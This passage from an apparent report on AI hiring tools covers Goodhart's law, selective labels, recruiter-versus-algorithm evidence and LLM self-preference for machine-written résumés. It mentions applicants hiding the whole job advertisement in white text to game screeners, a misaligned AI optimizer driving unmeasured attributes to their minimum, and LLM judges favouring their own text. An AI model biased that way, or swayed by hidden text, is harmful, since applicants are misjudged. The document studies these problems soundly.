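So far we have assumed that the tool measures M perfectly. Real scores contain errors, and selecting only the highest scorers favours people whose errors raised their scores. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The most basic, called regressional, is that selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal.

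Suppose the score is M + E, where E is luck, such as a convenient test question or a well-turned phrase. If E varies as much as M and is unrelated to it, the top 5% by score average 1.46 standard deviations above the mean in both skill (M) and luck (E). If the firm takes only the top 1%, both averages rise to about 1.88. Stricter selection finds people with more skill, but the score also overstates their skill by more.

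*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this form of the problem is the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' theorem to discount the measure. That would give the employer realistic expectations. But if every score is equally unreliable, discounting them all by half doesn't change the ranking, so the firm hires the same people.

Stricter selection can also backfire. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect depends on how often very large errors occur (the tails of the error distribution). They distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong version, where it does harm.

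Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants hide the whole job advertisement in white text on their résumés and get enormous scores, although they are only average on M. The tool measures everyone else accurately. If the firm hires 50 people, these ten take a fifth of the places and the average M of the hires is about 1.7. If it hires only ten, they take every place and the average M is 0. A firm with that many applicants per job would do better to set a lower cut-off and then use a different check on those who pass.

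### Where applicants put their effort

A score that rewards a measured trait gives applicants, including the majority who don't hide text on their résumés, a reason to spend time on that trait and neglect an unmeasured one. This can lower the unmeasured trait even if the two were originally uncorrelated.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard economic treatment, starts with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

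In the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure (task 1) and one it can't (task 2). The employer chooses α, the reward per unit of measured performance. If it is best for the worker to do some of both, the best reward is

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ describes how effort on one task changes the worker's cost of more effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. The denominator is positive, and it reduces the reward when the measure is noisy (a high σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (a high r).

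The numerator matters more here. The employer should reward the measured task less than its value alone would justify if the tasks compete for the worker's attention (C₁₂ is positive), and more if doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). In the extreme case, where both tasks draw on one pool of attention and the employer needs both, the best reward for the measured task is zero, which means paying a fixed wage. This assumes that people will do some work without any incentive.

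The model concerns pay and must be applied to hiring with care, because an employer has more to lose by ignoring a measure when choosing people than when paying them. The hiring equivalent of a fixed wage would be a lottery, which gives applicants no reason to neglect U but also reduces the average M of the hires from 2.06 to 0.

Now suppose every applicant gives up evenings of mentoring to practise coding, which raises M by 0.5 and lowers U by 0.5. The ranking doesn't change, so the firm hires the same 50 people, but they now average 2.56 on M and −0.5 on U. Their performance is still 2.06. If the practice improved their test scores but not their coding, their performance would be 1.56. The firm couldn't detect the loss by comparing its hires with the rejected applicants, because the rejected applicants gave up mentoring too.

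Not all preparation is gaming, however. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that a job applicant can learn material that will help at work, or memorise answers found online. The scoring rule influences which they choose. A version of their classroom example, moved to hiring, has a coding test and an interview:

- An hour memorising leaked answers adds 3 points to the test.
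- An hour rehearsing scripts adds 3 points to the interview.
- An hour learning to program adds 2 points to each.

If the employer counts only the test, memorising earns 3 points and learning earns 2. If it counts both results equally, learning earns 4 points and memorising earns 3, even though learning isn't the quickest way to improve either result. If learning added only 1 point to each, an applicant could replace an hour of it with 20 minutes of memorising and 20 minutes of rehearsing and get the same results in 40 minutes. No rule that rewards better results would then give a purely score-seeking applicant a reason to learn. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. When it is impossible, a weighted sum of the results is enough to encourage the right effort.

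Applicants in this model care only about the score, so they put no effort into activities that affect none of the results, and they would neglect U. Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers, by contrast, willingly do some unrewarded work. Real applicants also have friends, current jobs and other employers to impress, so they are unlikely to abandon U altogether.

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who don't fully understand the scoring rule and who want a reasonably high chance of passing rather than the highest possible score. Such applicants direct their effort according to what they believe about the tool, and those who expect to pass have less reason to sacrifice anything more to raise their score.

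In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI agent that pursues an objective covering only some of the attributes a person cares about. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Under further conditions, including that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the person ends up arbitrarily badly off.

The result assumes that attributes compete for limited resources and that the agent keeps optimising until the objective can rise no further. One of the paper's examples limits the sum of the squares of four attributes to 100. If the same limit applied to only M and U, a balanced person could have about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. Someone with 8 of M and 6 of U has a total of 14, so a little specialisation barely lowers the total. Raising M from 8 to its maximum of 10 reduces U from 6 to 0, and the total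 falls to 10.

A tool that only ranks people doesn't reduce anyone's unmeasured traits, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about optimizing a proxy doesn't apply directly to the ranking. Their paper also shows that the problem disappears if the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged and values the others correctly. The theorem is more relevant to applicants who reshape themselves over years of school and work, though even they rarely pursue one score to the limit.

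### The missing-outcomes problem

An employer that looks for these mistakes by checking how its hires turn out learns nothing about how the people it rejected would have performed. Computer scientists call this missing-outcomes problem "selective labels". *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives hiring as one of the standard cases.

Suppose a firm trains a tool on 400 past hires, three of whom had taken career breaks and happened to leave within months. The tool gives low scores to every applicant with a break, the firm hires none of them, and a year later its data still contain the same three people. If the tool had instead scored these applicants too high, the firm would have hired several, seen the results and lowered its estimate. A tool retrained every year can therefore continue to underrate unfamiliar applicants, because new hiring data tend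 to correct only the scores that were too high.

The lack of outcome data on rejected applicants doesn't always hurt the people an employer has treated unfairly. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a hiring manager who holds African American applicants to a higher standard than white ones. The few African Americans hired are then especially productive, and an algorithm trained on their results will predict higher productivity for African Americans and hire more of them. This only happens if the firm hired some people from the group and measured their work fairly, so it does little to help applicants of a kind the firm has never hired.

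Statistical methods can make up for some of the missing performance data on rejected applicants, given the right assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible results when decision-makers may have used information that isn't in the data, such as an applicant's manner at interview. A single answer requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded details, selection was unrelated to how they would have performed, and that people of every recorded type had some chance of selection. A firm that has rejected everyone without a degree doesn't meet the second requirement, however much data it has.

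In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used data from a Fortune 500 firm and tried three ways to deal with missing outcomes for applicants who were not interviewed. First, they looked only at interviewed applicants. Second, they estimated outcomes for the others from similar applicants who had been interviewed. Third, they compared screeners, some stricter than others, to whom the firm had randomly assigned applicants. If strict screeners were spotting hidden quality, the people they let through should have done better later, but they did not. That makes it less likely that the recruiters knew something important that the data left out.

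### Whether a modest proxy still beats a recruiter

A tool that misses half of what matters does worse than one that measures everything, but it may still choose better than a recruiter. Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would eventually have hired 32% of the applicants selected for interview by a conventional algorithm, and 27% of those selected by one that favours candidates whose prospects are more uncertain. The figure for its recruiters' choices was 10%. Being hired is itself a deficient criterion, since it depends on pleasing the firm's interviewers. For a small group of hires with performance ratings and promotion records, the algorithms' scores also seemed to track those outcomes better than a model of the recruiters' choices did.

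Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, have better data on what happened after hiring. They studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for routine service jobs, with results of green, yellow or red. The test increased the length of time that new hires stayed by about 25%. Managers could overrule it, and those who did so more often ended up with people who left sooner. (The researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent overruling may just mean that the green applicants had turned the job down.)

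Those managers may have accepted shorter stays to get a quality the test missed. Hoffman and colleagues checked this with output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that overruling the test raised it. Output was also similar for green, yellow and red hires. That resembles the zero-correlation case, in which a tool selects for one trait and leaves the other roughly unchanged. But output per hour is a narrow measure, and workers in these jobs mostly did a single task on their own, so there may have been little U to lose.

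A tool can select better performers than a recruiter does and still select people with less of U, the trait it doesn't measure, which here is patience. Suppose M and U are uncorrelated, and a recruiter notices both but judges them badly, so that the rating is M + U plus a random error with a variance of 6. The recruiter's top 5% would average 0.73 on each trait, for a performance of 1.46. The top 5% chosen by the tool, which measures only M, would average 2.06 on M and 0 on U, for a performance of 2.06. An employer that cares about performance should choose the tool, but its staff will be less patient than the recruiter's hires would have been.

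Real recruiters may judge candidates less well than this one does, though. In a study of software hiring that Li and colleagues cite, recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, which leaves little time to notice U.

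## Whether the tools favour people who resemble past hires

Some screening tools favour people who resemble past hires because employers wrote rules that select for resemblance, such as rejecting anyone with a gap in employment or without a particular job title. Others learn to favour them from data on current employees. But in the most careful experiment on a learned model, the model picked less conventional people than the firm's own recruiters did.

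### Requirements that describe an ideal hire

*Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. It also surveyed 8,720 current and former "hidden workers", people who could work, or work more hours, but whom hiring processes tend to miss. About 63% of the employers used recruiting software, mostly to filter or rank applicants at the start.

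Among employers with such software, 88% said it filtered out people who could do a high-skilled job but didn't match the exact criteria. For middle-skilled jobs the figure was 94%. Both figures include employers who answered "sometimes", who made up between a quarter and a third of the total. The 60% to 70% who answered "often" or "always" are more informative, because any recruiter or imperfect filter sometimes rejects a good applicant.

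Even those answers are only opinions, since executives rarely find out how rejected candidates would have performed. The survey also didn't cover whether recruiters reading the same applications would have missed fewer good candidates. It does show that many employers keep using filters they distrust.

Employers can more easily answer questions about what the software does. In the survey, 48% said they filtered out applicants for middle-skilled jobs who had been out of work for more than six months. Only employers that used software to filter or rank applicants saw this question, so the figure is a little under 30% of the whole sample. Joseph Fuller gives a higher figure, half of US employers, in *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* in Communications of the ACM. The rule applies whatever the reason for the gap, whether a difficult pregnancy, a sick parent or a year of idleness.

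Employers also tend to add requirements without removing old ones. For middle-skilled jobs, 72% of employers reused an old job posting with few or no changes. Fuller told Communications of the ACM that some advertisements for shop assistants now list an average of 30 skills, when four or five are known to be associated with success. If 80% of capable applicants met each requirement, independently of the others, a list of six would leave 26% of them and a list of twelve would leave 7%. Real requirements overlap, so the loss is smaller, but a long list can exclude most capable applicants even if each item looks reasonable.

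But the candidates who pass the filter may not resemble past hires. In the same survey, 47% of executives said that half or fewer of their recent middle-skilled hires had met every requirement in the posting. The posting describes an ideal employee who is more conventional than the real ones. A firm that enforced it strictly might reject people like its current staff. It could check by running its employees' old résumés through the filter.

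Fuller blames the specification for these failures, since "code just does what it's asked to". An employer can delete a rule about career gaps in a few minutes, but a preference that nobody wrote down is much harder to remove.

### Learning from current employees

The hiring-games company pymetrics used a recipe that shows how a model can acquire such a preference. Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained its data for 2018 to 2022, describe the steps:

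1. The employer chooses at least 50 current employees in the role. Their play in online games provides data on traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning.
2. The vendor labels these employees as positive examples and uses random profiles from its own database as negative examples.
3. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart.
4. Each applicant plays 12 or 16 games and gets a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.5 the result is "recommend", and below it "do not recommend".

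Choosing the 50 or more employees is the main way the employer influences the result. If both groups count equally in training, an ideal classifier would give an applicant with game-play pattern *x* the score

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{f_{\text{staff}}(x)}{f_{\text{staff}}(x)+f_{\text{database}}(x)},$$

where *f* is how common the pattern is in each group. A score above 0.5 therefore means that the pattern is more common among the chosen employees than in the database. Nothing in the formula measures how well anyone does the job.

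Using only an employer's best people as positive examples does not always fix this. Suppose a firm has 100 employees in a role, of whom 60 play the games cautiously and 40 boldly. The best 50 performers include 20 of the cautious employees and 30 of the bold ones, so a bold employee is more than twice as likely to be a top performer. In the vendor's database, 30% of people are cautious and 70% are bold.

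| Positive examples | Negative examples | Cautious applicant's score | Bold applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 employees | Database | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Best 50 employees | Database | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Best 50 employees | Other 50 employees | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The model still rejects bold applicants when its positive examples are the firm's 50 best employees. The firm employs so many cautious people that even its best employees are more cautious than the people in the database, and the model learns that difference. To learn that bold employees do better, it would have to compare strong and weak employees in the same job, but this method leaves out the weak ones.

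The example is invented, and it leaves out a point in the method's favour. Current employees passed the firm's interviews and kept their jobs, so part of what distinguishes them from random people may well be an ability to do the work. It is unclear how large that part is, because Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how well the game scores predict performance.

A model that learns from a small group can also pick up coincidences. Communications of the ACM reports that a law firm's client was vetting a résumé tool and found that the tool's ideal candidate was named Jared and played lacrosse. With 50 employees and many game features, some features will separate the two groups by chance.

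Yet this method can also recommend people whom a résumé filter would reject. The games take no account of degrees, job titles or career breaks, so a self-taught programmer or a returning carer starts on equal terms with everyone else. The models also recommended 58% of applicants on average, so the bar wasn't very high. A tool like this may recommend people with more varied backgrounds but more similar temperaments.

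### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

Amazon's experiment is the standard example of a hiring model that reproduced past patterns. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, describes a team that began building software in 2014 to rate candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

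The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing various kinds of code. They favoured résumés with verbs that were more common among male engineers, including "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon corrected the models for those terms but had no guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

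The Amazon case shows that a model can learn how past applicants wrote instead of what they could do. It is weaker evidence that such a tool would fill a company with similar people. According to Dastin's sources, the models often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs and produced results "almost at random". No one compared the tool's choices with those of Amazon's recruiters.

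### An experiment with the opposite result

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) made that comparison at another large company. The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand applications for a software engineering job, received over four years, to predict who would get an offer. The model used education, past employers, job titles, listed skills and the other words on the résumé, but not names or demographic data. Its designers did nothing to correct for past bias and even counted applicants whom recruiters had never interviewed as failures, so if learned models simply copy past decisions, this one should have.

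Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A randomly chosen half of the 800 automatically got an interview, while experienced recruiters decided whom to interview from the other half, as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

Recruiters in the usual process interviewed about 50 of every 100 candidates the model had flagged. Automatic selection raised that to about 80, and the other 20 withdrew. The extra 30 are people the model liked and the recruiters would have turned down, most often for lack of qualifications. Nobody can identify these people individually, because in the automatic group the recruiters' rejections never took effect. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so Cowgill could calculate how often they passed:

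$$\text{pass rate of the extra candidates}=\frac{\text{offer rate}_{\text{automatic}}-\text{offer rate}_{\text{usual}}}{\text{interview rate}_{\text{automatic}}-\text{interview rate}_{\text{usual}}}.$$

The answer was 37%, which means about 11 additional offers for every 100 flagged candidates. The extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those whom both the model and the recruiters chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and 12% less likely to show evidence of a competing offer when they negotiated, which suggests other employers were overlooking them too.

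Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill measured productivity by the lines of code they added and deleted each day. This measure is crude, since good work can mean writing less code. However, colleagues reviewed all the code, and the firm didn't reward people for the number of lines.

The gains came from candidates with unconventional backgrounds. They included graduates of less prestigious colleges and people with no referral, no previous work experience or no time at a competitor, as well as women and members of racial minorities. At this company, interviewers rated the model's choices about the same as the recruiters' for general aptitude but higher for leadership and cultural fit, qualities that critics expect software to miss.

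The size of the gain for each kind of candidate is unclear, because the March 2020 draft has a heading for those results with nothing under it. The leadership and fit ratings cover only some candidates, because the firm introduced them partway through. The experiment also covers only one job in one place.

The model also never rejected anyone. Applicants below its threshold still went to the recruiters, so the firm could still hire unusual people whom the recruiters liked. Cowgill found that the model's choices passed more often than the recruiters' choices, even when the model had no more interviews to give out. But success rates don't show how varied the firm's hires would be if the model alone decided.

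The experiment also shows why reading a model's weights can mislead. Suppose a model deducts one point for an unknown college, while recruiters in effect deduct three. An auditor who looks only at the model will find a penalty, yet graduates of unknown colleges do better under the model than they did under the recruiters. Cowgill found that a trait's weight in the model often differed in sign from the model's effect on people with that trait.

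### How a model can learn from exceptions

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) suggests how a model can improve on the decisions it learned from. Recruiters may be biased against unfamiliar candidates, but they are also inconsistent. The weather, a sports result or a passing mood can lead a recruiter to interview somebody they would normally reject. These lapses are accidental experiments that show how unfamiliar candidates do when given a chance.

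In a simple version of the theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a familiar and an unfamiliar candidate. The familiar one would pass the interview with probability *p*₀, and the unfamiliar one with a higher probability, *p*₁. The recruiter picks the unfamiliar candidate only a fraction *q* of the time. As at Cowgill's company, the data record who got an offer, but not who had an interview. A model therefore estimates *q* × *p*₁ for unfamiliar candidates and (1 − *q*) × *p*₀ for familiar ones, and always picks the type with the higher estimate. It prefers the unfamiliar type when

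$$q>\frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}.$$

If familiar candidates pass 30% of the time and unfamiliar ones 60%, the threshold is one third.

| How often recruiters pick the unfamiliar candidate | Model's estimate, unfamiliar | Model's estimate, familiar | Pass rate of recruiters' picks | Pass rate of model's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 42% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 36% | 30% |
| Never | 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |

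In the 40% case, the model learns from biased decisions but ends up less biased than the people who made them. In the 20% case, it does more harm than the recruiters did, because they occasionally gave unfamiliar candidates a chance and the model never does. When the difference in quality is larger, the recruiters' decisions can be less inconsistent and the model will still improve on them. If unfamiliar candidates passed 90% of the time, the threshold for inconsistency would fall to one quarter.

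The explanation depends on the exceptions being random. Suppose recruiters interview people without degrees only when a trusted colleague recommends them, and the recommendation isn't in the data. The model would predict that everyone without a degree will do as well as the few who were recommended. That mistake favours unconventional applicants, but the firm may reverse it sharply once the new hires disappoint.

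When interviewers are biased, the firm may have plenty of exceptions to learn from, but its records of how they turned out are wrong. If interviewers fail half of the unfamiliar candidates who deserve to pass, the model's estimate in the 40% case falls from 0.24 to 0.12, below the 0.18 for familiar candidates.

Employers should be suspicious of a model that reproduces their past decisions almost perfectly, because it probably had few exceptions to learn from. Experienced recruiters may provide worse training data than novices for the same reason, if experience makes them more consistent without making them less biased. Adopting the model can also leave fewer exceptions for later training, because a consistent model doesn't produce the ones that come from recruiters' changing moods. Deliberate exploration, which Li and colleagues tested, is one way to replace them.

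Cowgill's result doesn't hold everywhere. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, a conventional algorithm trained on past outcomes improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. A firm could get some idea of which result to expect by giving several recruiters the same résumés and measuring how much they disagree.

### What human recruiters prefer

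Recruiters also have a type of candidate in mind. *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012) drew partly on 120 interviews with people involved in hiring at elite professional service firms. Employers wanted candidates who were competent, but also similar to themselves in leisure pursuits, experiences and how they presented themselves. Rivera reports that concerns about shared culture "often outweighed concerns about productivity alone". According to Chief Learning Officer's *Playmates vs. Professionals*, more than 70% of the evaluators she interviewed at law firms named fit as the most important criterion.

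These firms recruit from a narrow pool for jobs that involve long hours with colleagues and clients, so a manager filling warehouse jobs may care less about shared hobbies. The findings also don't show that the candidates who fitted in did worse work. But they make it hard to treat human judgement as a neutral standard for assessing software, because a firm that hires people who enjoy the same sports as its current staff already favours people who resemble past hires.

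Rivera's findings also suggest another way to read Cowgill's. Cowgill's model learned to predict who would pass interviews with the company's own engineers, and the candidates it chose scored well on cultural fit. It may have picked people with unusual résumés whom the engineers still found likeable. If so, the new hires had more varied backgrounds but perhaps not more varied personalities.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study of job testing helps show what happens when managers overrule a score. The 15 firms in the study introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer on average, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion*.

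Managers could overrule the test for someone whose experience or personality seemed a good fit. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who did this more often than others made worse hires, even when their applicant pools were similar. Perhaps these managers mistook familiarity for quality, as Rivera's evaluators may have done. The data can't confirm this because they don't record whether the people a manager favoured resembled the manager or the existing staff.

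Recruiters may not provide much of a check on the software once they know what it recommends. In Cowgill's experiment, recruiters who judged the flagged candidates independently agreed with the model about 60% of the time, excluding candidates who withdrew. Recruiters who knew the model's choice agreed with it 85% of the time, although nobody had told them how the model worked or how well it performed. An employer that relies on recruiters to spot unusual candidates the software passes over should probably have them read the applications before they see the scores.

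### Which designs narrow the pool and which widen it

How a tool treats people who don't match its template probably matters more than whether it uses machine learning. A filter that rejects them can only shrink the group a recruiter considers, so fixed requirements about career gaps, job titles and degrees narrow the pool in most cases. The exception is a vacancy with so many applicants that the recruiter would never have reached the unusual ones. In that case, screening for a few essential skills could bring some of them to the top.

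Among learned models, those that compare current staff with outsiders are the most likely to favour people who resemble those staff. Models that compare good outcomes with bad ones are more likely to widen the pool, if the firm has hired a reasonable variety of people and judged them fairly.

Cowgill tested a tool that gave extra candidates an interview and rejected nobody, so it could only widen the pool. The company had to expand its interviewing capacity to do this. Most employers, however, buy screening tools because they have too many applicants and too little time. They could use the same model to reject everyone below its threshold, and the unusual candidates whom only a recruiter would have noticed would then be among the first rejected.

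## Whether language models prefer machine-written résumés

In the main experiment on this question, most LLMs strongly preferred résumé summaries they had written to ones written by people. Much of this seems to be a preference for machine-written text in general rather than for a model's own writing. But the comparison with human writing used models from 2024 or earlier, and those models read only one paragraph of each résumé.

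### An experiment with 2,245 résumés

Xu and colleagues ran their summary-swapping test on 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site. Job seekers in 24 occupations, from chefs to engineers, had written these résumés before generative AI became widespread. In the test, each of nine LLMs chose between its own summary and the job seeker's.

Eight of the nine models preferred their own résumé summaries. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing, six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had a self-preference of between 67% and 82%. This figure is the difference between how often a model would choose its own summary and how often it would choose an equally good human one. GPT-4o's 82% means that it would choose its own about 91 times in 100 and the human version 9 times.

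Smaller models had weaker preferences. Mistral-7B's gap was 28%, and the smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, had none.

### Whether the machine's version is simply better

An LLM's summary might deserve to win because it is clearer or contains more information. One of the paper's samples suggests that information matters. The person's summary says they want a customer service job and mentions a friendly attitude. GPT-4-turbo's summary of the same résumé mentions a degree, fluency in Twi and high customer satisfaction ratings, all taken from other sections. The models that judged the summaries couldn't see those sections, so a sensible recruiter with the same information might also have preferred GPT-4-turbo's version.

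To control for quality, Xu and colleagues adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also recruited 18 people online, half of whom compared human and machine summaries without knowing which was which. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B still chose their own summaries in cases where these readers preferred the human version.

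This is good evidence that quality alone doesn't explain the models' preference, but the readers and the models had slightly different tasks. The readers could open the full résumé and picked the summary that represented it better, while the models saw only the two summaries and picked the stronger candidate. Some of their disagreement may come from that difference.

To control for the extra information, the researchers ran a second version of the experiment in which they told each model to polish the person's summary without adding or removing anything, which is probably closer to what many applicants do. The published coefficients imply gaps of 47% to 69% for the same six models, and GPT-4o's falls from 82% to about 49%. The extra information probably explains part of the original preference, but a large preference remains without it. Some of that remaining preference may be deserved, since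 the instructions asked for clearer writing.

If models recognised and favoured their own prose, they should also prefer it to another model's. Most of the evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over Llama's after the statistical adjustment. But none of the three models significantly preferred its own summaries to the others' when human readers' judgements were used as the standard.

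Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found a similar pattern outside hiring. He reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five older models chose between human and machine-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time. But models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than expected from its general appeal, a difference that could be chance. An advantage of 4 points or more would probably have shown up in the data.

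An applicant may therefore not need to guess which LLM the employer uses, since writing the résumé with any good chatbot might provide most of the benefit. That is closer to the critics' claim that hiring tools favor machine-sounding text than to strict self-preference, in which a model favors its own output.

### The simulated shortlist and two remedies

To estimate how this could affect hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting. They pooled the human-written and machine-written versions of five candidates' summaries and asked an LLM to choose four of the ten. They did this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. An unbiased model would choose two of each on average.

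On average across three models, the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. If 60% is a ratio, machine-written versions took about 2.5 of the four shortlist places. If it is a gap in percentage points, which is how the paper uses "more likely" elsewhere, they took more than three.

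The effect would probably be smaller for real employers, because their tools usually evaluate more than a summary. The advantage also depends on how many other applicants use a chatbot. If everyone uses one, nobody gains from it, but if nearly everyone does, the few who write their own summaries compete mostly against text the model prefers.

The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. This reduced the gap from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3-70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. In the other, they took a majority vote among each large model and two small Llama models that had little or no self-preference. This reduced all three gaps to between 23% and 30%.

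The vote may be a worse remedy than it looks, because replacing the two small models with coin flips would halve the bias without improving judgement. GPT-4o's own summary would win about 70.5% of the time, for a gap of 41%: both coins would pick it 25% of the time, and the coins would split 50% of the time, in which case GPT-4o picks it 91% of the time. The coins would also halve the large model's advantage over chance at recognising a strong candidate. The small models may be better than coins, but the researchers tested the vote only for its effect on bias. An employer could instead remove the summary before scoring, since the facts are in the rest of the résumé.

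### Results from newer models

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on recent models. Eleven LLMs wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the same models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the models scored the CV and letter together, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the strongest self-preference, scoring its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. GPT-5-mini's figure was 0.19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had essentially no self-preference. These effects are small compared with the 2.25-point gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the candidates when the models scored the CV alone.

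A candidate could still miss out on an interview because of their choice of writing tool. In the worst pairing, all the stronger candidates used a small free model and all the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their place as a result. About two more lost theirs even when everyone used the same model, because adding a letter changed the scores.

Pagan and colleagues could explain nearly all of these preferences by measurable features of the text. When the models saw only the letters, they rewarded similarity to the job advertisement most and readability considerably less. After accounting for such features, knowing which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more. A person could in principle write in the favoured style too, but doing so amounts to echoing the advertisement, which embedding matching also rewards.

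There were no human-written letters in the experiment, so it can't show whether the large gap between human and machine text persists in newer models. Studies of LLMs as judges outside hiring are mixed:

- *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither to any real extent.
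- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that apparent self-preference nearly vanished on a mathematics test once the researchers allowed for how well each model could judge. On a multiple-choice test, 7 of 11 models still showed it.
- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge favoured its own model's answers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. However, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own answers when it ranked them and marked them down when it scored them.

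Self-preference has therefore not disappeared from newer models, but its size and direction depend on the model and how researchers measure it. It seems unwise to apply the 67% to 82% range to a screening tool bought today.

### Wording, layout and order

An LLM's assessment of a candidate can also change for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. They presented each candidate's qualifications in five ways: the original bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI polish and one with the scrambled layout that a poor parser produces. Automatic checks removed any version that changed the facts.

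The models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates for the same job. Changing the presentation altered the result for 28.5% to 45.6% of pairs, depending on the model. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that was best at recognising stronger candidates, the result changed for 29.6% of pairs.

Some of those changes are harmless, such as a swap between two equally good candidates. But only a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so many of Llama's changes must have involved candidates who differed in competence. A change can also correct a mistake. The main limitation is that the researchers tested small open models, and a large employer may well use a better one.

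The order of the résumés affects a model's choice when it compares candidates directly. Roy and colleagues tested their six forms of question on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, using four larger open models and asking each question 20 times. In comparisons of two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it was shown second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it was shown first. When the models ranked four résumés, the strongest fared best when it was shown last.

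Asking about one résumé at a time avoids this problem, but the form of the question still matters. Scores from 0 to 100 best reflected changes in qualifications, while decisions to shortlist or reject often didn't reflect them. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, yet the model shortlisted both versions every time. With checklists, the models reliably detected added qualifications, but their success rate for detecting missing ones ranged from 26% to 87%.

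An employer can reduce order effects by having the model score each résumé separately or by running each comparison in both orders. Sensitivity to wording is harder to remove, because the employer receives only one version of each résumé.

### What the models reward

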